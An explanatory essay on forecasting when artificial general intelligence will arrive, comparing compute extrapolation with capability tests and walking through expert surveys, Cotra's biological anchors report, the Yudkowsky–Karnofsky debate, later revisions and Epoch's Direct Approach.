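# Timing AGI: extrapolating compute versus testing for specific capabilities

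## What is being dated, and the two ways of dating it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do virtually all the cognitive work humans can. Forecasters usually predict its arrival with a timeline, which is a probability distribution over dates, such as a 10% chance by a given year and a 50% chance by a later one.

Forecasters build AGI timelines in two main ways. Some use compute-based extrapolation, which takes a quantity that has grown steadily, chiefly the compute used to train AI models, and projects it forward to the level at which they expect AGI. Others pick a specific ability that AI still lacks, such as learning on the job or making an original discovery, and use it as a litmus test, treating its arrival as the sign that AGI is near. Forecasters who apply these two methods to the same systems often reach very different dates, in part because they are dating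 different things.

### Definitions of the endpoint

According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the phrase "artificial general intelligence" became popular around the turn of the century among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Earlier ideas of a generally intelligent machine included physical skills. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. As robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs, researchers gradually dropped physical tasks from their definitions, and AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the idea altogether, arguing that there are only different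 abilities for different problems, some of them in tension with one another. If she is right, AGI has no natural boundary, and researchers have to choose one when they define it.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is a lower bar than "virtually all". Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's then-new model, Claude Opus 4.5, more or less met this definition. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 biological anchors report, disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, noting that the model could not yet run a vending machine profitably, but conceded that the term was too vague to be worth arguing about much. Cotra proposed dating a "self-sufficient AI population" instead, meaning AI systems that, with the chips, robots and power supply behind them, could go on copying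 themselves if every human died. Cotra thought this might exist within five years and more likely than not within ten.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether or not its abilities are human-like. Forecasters often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. Transformative AI could come before AGI, if a collection of narrower systems did enough of the economy's work. It could also come well after, if law or cost kept a capable system inside the company that built it. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. Software spreads faster than dynamos did,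 so the lag may be much shorter this time. Still, as Sarma and colleagues note, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI" from full AGI. Legg defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the ordinary mental work most people can do. Full AGI would also match the rarest human feats, such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. In December 2025 Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

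Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, now expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). By AGI, Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which is closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. If Legg still holds to his December 2025 dates, the two founders' forecasts for full AGI differ by roughly one to five years, although they sound alike in headlines that quote both men on "AGI".

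### What researchers said when the wording changed

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) shows how far wording alone can move a date. The survey, conducted in autumn 2023, put almost the same question in two forms to 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. One form asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other asked about "full automation of labor", which is reached when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. Both included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

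The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116, 69 years later. The dates for a 10% chance also differed, at 2027 and 2037.

This is odd, because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The same team had also found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but offer several possible explanations. Only the first question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The second followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may push people towards later dates. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".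 Or they may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. This is plausible because Sarma and colleagues describe the full-automation question as requiring economic deployment, although its wording rules that out.

The same survey has a second framing effect. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone would reach a certain probability, and the other half gave its probability by a certain year. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's even-odds date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that turning the raw answers into a curve takes further judgement, because an analyst must first fit a distribution to each person's three answers and then choose a way to pool them. The survey is still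 useful for tracking changes between rounds, since wording that stayed the same can't easily explain them. The even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence came forward by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023.

The organisers ran a fourth round in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed its results as "coming soon". The best newer figures come from a different panel, surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026 the institute asked when most of its panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human.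 The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050.

If the event has only an 80% chance of happening at all, its overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). The experts' conditional probability is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so their unconditional even-odds date falls somewhere between those years. This is approximate, since medians of separate answers do not combine exactly. Superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-range questions, gave a conditional median of 2047.

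Recent history suggests that all these dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. For example, one question asked the institute's own panel how long a software task an AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, and a new model scored 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

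### Compute, and the number that extrapolation lacks

Surveys collect conclusions. Compute-based extrapolation is an attempt to derive one, and it needs a few units.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would complete nearly 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days. Forecasters describe growth in compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a rise from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP is three orders of magnitude. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the training compute of leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. At that rate, it grows by an order of magnitude about every eighteen months.

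Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, which get the same result from less calculation. If, in one year, physical compute grows 4.5-fold and better algorithms cut the calculation needed for a given result to a third, effective compute grows 13.5-fold (4.5 × 3), a little over one order of magnitude.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and compute. For a language model, the error measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. In the formula that Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowers the error by about 11%. Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the forecasting inputs that have real predictive value. But the formula predicts only error, and inferring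 from it whether a model can do a lawyer's job requires a further assumption.

That assumption is where the difficulty sits. Call today's effective compute C, the level at which the forecaster expects AGI R (the requirement), and the growth rate g, in orders of magnitude a year. Then

years to AGI = log₁₀(R / C) / g.

The forecaster can measure C and g, at least roughly, but must guess R, which nobody has measured. At the growth rate from the example above, about 1.13 orders of magnitude a year, compute would reach a requirement four orders of magnitude above today's level in three and a half years. Reaching a requirement ten orders above would take almost nine years, assuming growth continued at that rate throughout. The biological anchors report based its requirement on estimates of the computation in the brain, and other models use other proxies.

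The speed is also uncertain. Growth can slow if investment falls away, and it can exceed its old trend if AI helps with AI research. Compute may also be a poor proxy for progress as a whole. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to imagine that the past decade had seen only half as much of each of five inputs. The respondents estimated that halving the fall in the price of computing would have reduced progress the most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress the least. But the answers for all five were fairly close, which is evidence against the common view that cheaper computing is the dominant input.

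### What a litmus test can show

A litmus test gives a forecaster the opposite problem. It marks a definite point on the way to AGI, and anyone can check whether AI has reached it, but it doesn't show how fast AI is getting there. People have proposed such tests for decades. In the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. ARC-AGI, a more recent test, is a set of visual puzzles. The value of a result depends on how the test relates to AGI.

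A test is necessary if any AGI would pass it. A test for learning on the job is plausibly necessary, since a system that could not learn this way would struggle with much ordinary professional work. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra cited learning on the job and flexible long-term memory as a reason the AI agents of early 2026 did worse on long, open-ended projects, even as they surpassed human experts on one-shot tasks.

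A test is sufficient if nothing short of AGI could pass it. Good candidates are scarce. Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but was no use for anything else. Mitchell makes the general point that a person's score on the bar exam or the SAT, an American college entrance test, is good evidence of their other abilities, but a machine with the same score may lack them. A test can be made sufficient by covering everything, as the Forecasting Research Institute's list of occupations does, but a system that passes such a test is already AGI, so the result comes too late to help forecast it.

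A pass on most tests is simply evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. It is the probability of the observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to AGI within five years, so the odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. An AI system then passes a test, and the forecaster judges that a pass had a 60% chance if AGI is that near and a 20% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the probability becomes 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%.

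The same judgement commits the forecaster to lowering the estimate if the system fails. Failure has a probability of 40% if AGI is near and 80% if it is not, so it would halve the odds to 0.125 and reduce the probability that AGI is near to about 11%. A forecaster who would raise the estimate after a pass but leave it unchanged after a failure is not treating the test as evidence.

How much a pass should change the forecast depends on the ratio, which developers can lower. If a laboratory trains its models on problems like those in the test, a pass becomes more likely even when AGI is far away. If that likelihood rises from 20% to 50%, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, and a pass raises the forecaster's probability that AGI is near only from 20% to about 23%. Several passes can together be strong evidence, but their ratios can simply be multiplied only if the tests measure different things,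 because a second test of much the same skill adds less evidence.

If every AGI would pass a test and today's best system fails it, that system is not AGI. But the failure is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. It is almost certain whether AGI is three years away or thirty, so the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is near 1 and the forecast should barely change. The missing ability may be the last obstacle, which a single good idea could overcome, or it may be the first of many. To tell which, a forecaster needs to know how fast AI is approaching the ability, for instance from test scores over several years. This is also extrapolation, with the test's pass mark in place of the compute requirement.

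## Biological anchors: a date from the computation of the brain

The brain is the one working example of general intelligence, so forecasters started with it when estimating how much computation AGI would need. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated from the retina, whose computations neuroscientists understood best, to estimate that the whole brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. Supercomputers seemed likely to reach that speed by about 2010, and Moravec expected human-level AI around the same time. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure, 2 × 10^16 operations a second, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023.

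By 2010 supercomputers had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but nobody had built anything like AGI on them. In 1999, Moravec had already moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kurzweil predicted AGI itself for the late 2020s.

Both men compared the power of computers with the computation needed to run a brain and left out the computation needed to train one. This omission was natural in 1988, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). A programmer then wrote a chess program and ran it, and few systems needed a long training phase first. In modern deep learning, which trains large neural networks on masses of data, training takes vastly more computation than a single use of the finished model.

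### From a brain to a training run

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* estimates when transformative AI will arrive. It assumes that a model with roughly the computing power of a brain would be transformative if trained on hard enough tasks. Cotra estimated how much compute this training would take with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody could pay for it. Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the work on AI safety, and posted it in September 2020. Scott Alexander explained the calculation step by step in *Biological Anchors* (2022), on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

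Cotra's estimate begins with how much computation the brain does. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had put this between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP a second. Multiplying the brain's roughly 10^15 synapses by about one spike a second each, and by perhaps one FLOP per spike, gives 10^15, in the middle of that range. After comparing several evolved and engineered systems, Cotra assumed that AI would be somewhat less efficient than nature and raised the figure tenfold, so the model would need 10^16 FLOP a second to run.

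Running the model was already feasible, since a Japanese supercomputer could do 10^17 FLOP per second. To estimate the computation needed for training, Cotra assumed that each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that training sets) accounts for about 10 of the model's FLOP per second. The model would then have 10^15 parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020. Scaling laws from earlier projects implied that training would take H × 10^30 FLOP, where H depends on the training horizon.

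The horizon is how long a model has to work at a task before it can learn whether it did well. A gambler at a slot machine finds out in a second, while the founder of a company may wait ten years. Training takes a huge number of attempts, and each attempt takes more computation when the task is long. Cotra considered short horizons of up to a few minutes, medium ones of hours and long ones of years, and each step up multiplied the computation needed for training by a thousand.

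The right horizon depends on whether hard tasks break down into easy ones. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence might produce a long essay by repeating that step, without training on whole essays. If research or management works the same way, a short horizon is enough. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* that technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis.

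Cotra added three anchors that estimate the requirement in other ways. The lifetime anchor treats childhood as a training run of 10^15 FLOP a second for about 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. The evolution anchor counts the computation of all animal nervous systems since neurons evolved, about 10^16 seconds ago. With some 10^20 of these animals alive at any moment, each performing about 10^5 FLOP a second (the level of a nematode worm), the total is 10^41 FLOP. The genome anchor assumes that AI could be as compact as human DNA, which holds the equivalent of about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. With a long training horizon, this gives around 10^33 FLOP.

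| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^33 | 30% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^36 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements of plausibility, and they add up to 90%. The other 10% covers the possibility that none of the anchors is right, according to a summary by Epoch AI. The estimates span seventeen orders of magnitude, but the highest and lowest largely cancel out in the weighted average of the exponents. That average is about 33, the same as for the medium-horizon network alone.

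### The year someone can pay for it

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. A training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost $10^16, or ten quadrillion dollars, many times the world's annual output. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap.

Cotra projected that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it approached 1% of the GDP of a large economy. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years. This was optimistic, because it had recently been halving every three to four years, but Cotra had heard promising reports about upcoming chips. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years.

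A rough calculation for 10^33 FLOP shows how these combine. By 2040 the price of compute has halved eight times, a factor of 256. If algorithms improve tenfold each decade, they contribute another factor of 100. Together these reduce the cost from $10^16 to about $390 billion. Spending that doubles every two years from $1 billion in 2025 reaches only about $180 billion in 2040, but a year later it exceeds the cost, which has kept falling.

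Cotra's full calculation used wide distributions for the compute requirement instead of round numbers. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. (Other summaries put the median at 2050 or 2055.) Cotra noted that these are, strictly, probabilities that a developer could afford enough compute. Cotra expected the model to be too optimistic about the next few years, when data or testing might hold developers back, and too pessimistic about the 2070s, because somebody would probably have found another route by then.

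If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the method's estimate of the years to AGI is the compute gap in orders of magnitude divided by the orders of magnitude gained each year. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so if AGI requires 10^35, the gap is 12 orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6 times a year adds 0.556 orders of magnitude annually (log₁₀ 3.6) and closes the gap in about 22 years. Growth of 10.7 times a year adds 1.03 and closes it in about 12 years. Counting from 2020, the two rates give 2042 and 2032.

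Even the slower of these is a decade earlier than Cotra's median. But the annual rate in the report falls over time. Once spending doubles only every two years, the three trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year, and at that pace 12 orders of magnitude would take 30 years.

The formula also shows that faster growth reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the effect of an error in the requirement. Raising the requirement by three orders of magnitude, the difference between a medium and a long horizon, delays the date by more than five years at the slower of the two example growth rates and by less than three years at the faster one.

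### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's replies

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* criticises all forecasts that take a quantity from biology and look for the year when computers match it. He wrote it as an imaginary conversation with Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), and had made much of the same argument shortly before in an essay for sceptics.

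Yudkowsky argues from the premise that brains and AI systems use computation differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. People can see that such a forecast would be absurd because they know how differently cells and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks a forecast based on the brain's computation looks reasonable only because people know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation. Neurons fire slowly, at most a few hundred times a second, and make up for it by working in enormous numbers at once. A chip can do billions of steps in sequence, so some tasks that take a brain a lot of computation should take a chip very little.

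Karnofsky largely accepts that AI will not be designed like the brain, and he doubts that anyone will reach transformative AI through the giant trial-and-error training run whose cost Cotra estimated. But he argues, as Cotra had in the report, that the estimate is still informative. If a developer can afford one method that would work, somebody will probably have used that method or a cheaper one. On this reading, the comparison with the brain sets a soft upper limit on the computation required, and any better design lowers the true figure.

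That reply works only if the compute-heavy route would succeed, and Yudkowsky separately holds that nobody can know in advance how much compute AGI requires. The date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much hardware AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Only the growth of hardware is easy to graph. Yudkowsky compares the forecasters to someone who searches for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. On this view, combining several anchors in one wide distribution does not help if none of them measures the right thing.

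Yudkowsky also doubted that the compute-heavy route would work. He thought a GPT-style model scaled up to Cotra's brain size would probably stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at a level he described as "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". (GPT-4 did not yet exist.) Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design was a strong contender, particularly with decades to improve it. The compute needed to train the design at brain scale sets an upper limit on what AGI requires only if the design would have kept improving. In that case, Karnofsky's inference holds even though brains and chips work differently.

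Even then, Karnofsky thought the method could only show which probabilities would be hard to defend, not supply a best-guess year. An essay titled *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* contrasts it with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra's model leaves out influences that are sure to matter, such as the difficulty of giving an AI enough practice at real research. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. For 2060, anything from 25% to 75% seemed reasonable to Karnofsky, because by then developers could afford almost any training run Cotra had considered. For 2036, Karnofsky had little sympathy for a figure below 10% or above 50%.

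The bounds involve judgement. Karnofsky said he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI did not arrive by 2060. That would normally mean a 60% to 65% probability of its arriving by then, but he lowered this to 50% because such a large claim carries a burden of proof.

Yudkowsky also argued from history. Platt's law, a half-joking generalisation credited to the writer Charles Platt, holds that forecasters always place strong AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's median was about thirty years ahead, and Yudkowsky suspected that an adjustable assumption about algorithms had helped produce that figure. Karnofsky replied that the data on past forecasts fit Platt's law poorly, that people who used Cotra's report had reached medians anywhere from 15 to 40 years out, and that Moravec had done rather well. Even if Moravec's 1988 forecast misses by a few decades, it was better than the common view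 of the time, which was that human-level AI was too remote to think about. This supports making such forecasts more than it supports the compute requirement in any one of them, since Moravec could have been roughly right about the date with the wrong calculation.

The last premise is that new methods will make the estimate obsolete. Researchers are always looking for ways to reach the next milestone with less compute, and three decades leave time for several changes of approach. Cotra's model did include better algorithms, but only as a steady reduction in the compute needed for the same kind of training. Yudkowsky tested that assumption against the past. If algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed task every two to three years, then the techniques of 2006, run on 8 to 16 times as much compute as DeepMind's AlphaGo used, should have been enough for professional-level Go. But in 2006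 researchers could barely train a network more than a few layers deep. Yudkowsky concluded that some advances make possible what no realistic amount of compute could have achieved before.

Karnofsky agreed that major new approaches were possible but would not bet on one becoming dominant by 2040. Deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and the more frequent shifts between approaches before 2012 may only have reflected slow progress. A better method would bring AGI sooner, so the estimated date could still be an upper limit.

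In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character raises a version of this last point, asking how the estimate can be both meaningless and predictably too late. Yudkowsky's character concedes that the challenge is partly fair and separates two claims. He argues that the biological calculation reveals very little about dates, and he has other reasons for thinking Cotra's dates are too late. The two claims have fared differently since.

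### A large model with few moving parts

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist criticized the structure of the report. Nostalgebraist argued that, despite the six anchors and many pages of estimates, the answer depends on very few numbers, above all on whether Moore's law (the long-running fall in the price of computing) continues. If it does, developers will eventually be able to afford the computation required by any of the anchors, even a rerun of animal evolution. Nostalgebraist added in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra admitted to having spent less time on that forecast than on any other main component.

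In the paper, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra also cited a study in which solution times for a standard set of optimisation problems, on fixed hardware, had halved every 13 months. Cotra deliberately chose a slower rate for the report, a halving every two to three years, because researchers can tune their algorithms directly to a narrow benchmark but could not yet do that for a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in language, vision and movement. Cotra warned that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment, and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the other direction.

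In a 2022 post, Alexander changed the weights on the anchors, cut maximum spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, slowed both economic growth and the fall in hardware prices, and restored the faster rate of algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065 because faster algorithmic progress pulled the date forward while most of the other changes pushed it back. This made the forecast look robust and hid how much individual inputs mattered. Changing one input at a time would have shown the effect of each.

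### What happened to the forecast

Cotra's model assumed that its trends would continue unchanged until AGI arrived. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, revised it in 2023 to let AI speed up its own development once it could do part of the work, and to let investment rise as AI's value became obvious. His report on the Open Philanthropy site estimates that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of them, with tasks weighted by economic value. A simulation of research spending and automation gave a median of three years to cross that gap. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, adds that Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. The feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

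In 2025 John Crox checked the inputs to Davidson's model against measurements that Epoch AI had since collected. Alexander used this comparison in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and found that most of Crox's criticisms also applied to Cotra's model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it had grown by a factor of 10.7.

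Cotra's 2020 forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close, so Cotra more or less foresaw the data-centre boom. The forecasts did not account for companies running each training job for longer. The large error was in algorithms, which Cotra expected to become 1.3 times as efficient each year but which became 3 times as efficient. The actual annual growth factor was about three times the forecast (10.7 / 3.6), with algorithms accounting for a factor of 2.3 and physical compute for a factor of 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the error came from algorithms, the component Cotra had studied least.

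Alexander attributes the underestimate to the AlexNet comparison being too easy. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the easiest improvements, and hard ones. By this standard, matching a 2012 image classifier is easy and advancing the best AI systems is hard. Cotra had expected the benchmark to overstate progress on transformative AI, but it understated that progress.

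According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox has put in Epoch's numbers, but Crox also lowered the model's compute requirement. The new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement accounts for the rest of the shift. To set it, Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's estimates of how much more compute full automation would take. This cut the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32, measured with 2022 algorithms. The growth rates come from data, but the new requirement depends on a guess about what share of research AI could do, and on Davidson's untested estimate of how much more compute the rest would need.

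The rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that cluster between threefold and fourfold a year. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× Per Year* (2025) finds that, between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to match an already achieved level of performance fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, so the higher figures cannot be used directly in Cotra's formula. If algorithms at the frontier had improved even 16-fold a year since 2020, while physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, the illustrative gap of 12 orders of magnitude would have closed in about seven years.

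Nostalgebraist correctly identified the model's weakness but misjudged where it would most distort the forecast. Moore's law has not mattered much, because developers look likely to reach the relevant levels of compute before it ends. The larger error was in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, which Nostalgebraist had raised only in a passing remark about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also expected faster algorithmic progress and criticised Cotra for treating such rates as fixed values. By then, Cotra had moved to a median forecast of 2040.

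Yudkowsky's criticisms have a mixed record. His complaint that Cotra's dates were too late looks correct. His guess that GPT-style models would stall soon after GPT-3 looks wrong, although today's systems also rely on training methods that GPT-3 lacked. Alexander counts Yudkowsky's prediction of new methods as unfulfilled because neural networks trained by gradient descent (repeated small corrections to the parameters) still dominate. The largest change has been the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of these models.

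This verdict is a little hard on Yudkowsky. He says in the dialogue that an advance within deep learning would be enough to upset Cotra's calculation if it cut the computation needed for training by more than half in two years. Algorithms that become three times as efficient each year cut it to a ninth in that time. The gains came without a new paradigm, but they were far larger than Cotra's model allowed for, which was the practical point of his objection.

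Karnofsky's defence has held up better for late dates than for early ones. The argument that transformative AI by 2060 deserved serious attention now looks cautious. The upper bound on its probability by 2036 looks too low, because anyone who accepts a corrected median of 2030 must put that probability well above 50%. An upper limit on the computation required can show that a late date is hard to defend, but it is much less useful for ruling out an early one, since a better algorithm may lower the requirement at any time.

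Nobody has observed how much compute AGI requires. Crox's 2030 agrees with the dates that many forecasters now favour, but those dates are also forecasts. Systems that fall short of AGI provide some evidence, because each one suggests that its own level of effective compute is not enough. Starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, growth by a factor of 10.7 a year leads to about 10^29 in 2026, measured in 2020 methods. That is far beyond the raw lifetime anchor of 10^24 and within one order of magnitude of the short-horizon estimate, which compute would pass in 2027 at the same rate. If AGI has not arrived by then, the requirement may be higher, or developers may have enough compute but lack the right data or training tasks. The formula cannot distinguish between these explanations because it accounts only for compute.

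## The Direct Approach: a date from prediction error

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) estimate the compute requirement from the measured performance of language models, whereas Cotra based it on the brain. They wrote their report, *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, for Epoch (now Epoch AI) and named the method the Direct Approach. It starts with a test of whether an expert judge can tell a model's text from human text over a given length. It then uses a scaling law to convert that length into an amount of training compute.

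The test assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". Suppose a grandmaster has to watch 250 moves, on average, before being confident that a chess program is not another grandmaster. Nearly all games end sooner than that, so the program must play at about grandmaster level. For transformative AI, Epoch chose writing scientific papers as the task, because cheap automated research would probably speed up economic growth.

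Barnett and Besiroglu also wanted a method that researchers could falsify before AGI arrived. The biological anchors yield no predictions about easier milestones, so nobody can check them early. The Direct Approach applies in principle to any task that a model can learn by imitation. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested trying it on noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where researchers already know how much compute mastery took.

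### From error to evidence

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this scaling law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and leave E, which no model can remove because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. The rest of the error, L − E, is the reducible error.

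In 2021, Barnett made a forecast that treated a figure like E as human-level performance. Barnett's *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* (2023) explains that this was a flaw because, under the scaling law, a model reaches E only with infinite compute. A forecaster therefore has to decide how close to E is close enough, and can use the judge to do so.

Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely the human and the model each are to write any given token. The judge starts at even odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio after every token. In logarithms, these ratios add up. If a human wrote the text, −ln p averages E under the human's probabilities and L under the model's, so each token adds L − E nats of evidence, on average, that the writer is human. For text that the model wrote, the evidence per token is nearly the same once the model is a good mimic. Liu (2024), in *Predicting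 AGI by the Turing Test*, gives the result in its simplest form:

tokens needed for a verdict ≈ ln(odds) / (L − E)

A judge who wants 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, needs ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats of evidence. If a model's reducible error is 0.1 nats per token, the judge gets that much in about 22 tokens, roughly one sentence. For the judge to need 10,000 tokens, the model's reducible error must fall to 0.00022 nats per token, about 455 times lower.

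That requires an enormous amount of compute. If developers split their compute optimally between parameters and data, reducible error is proportional to compute to the power −0.154, according to Liu's calculation from DeepMind's constants. Using a hundred times as much compute only halves the error, which doubles the length of text the model can write undetected. Cutting the error by a factor of 455 takes 455^(1/0.154), or about 10^17, times as much compute. By Liu's formula, reaching the starting point of 0.1 nats takes about 10^26 FLOP, so the total is about 10^43 FLOP, a hundred times Cotra's evolution anchor.

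### Allowing for human judges

No human judge knows those probabilities, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person reaches the same conclusions as the ideal judge, but slower by a constant "slowdown factor". A person with a slowdown factor of 10 needs ten times as many tokens, as if they noticed only a tenth of the evidence. The model can then have ten times the reducible error and still pass.

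Because error falls so slowly with compute, this correction lowers the compute estimate by eleven orders of magnitude. With a slowdown of 53, the model in the example can last 10,000 tokens with a reducible error of 0.0117 nats. Reaching that error takes about a million times the starting compute, or about 10^32 FLOP.

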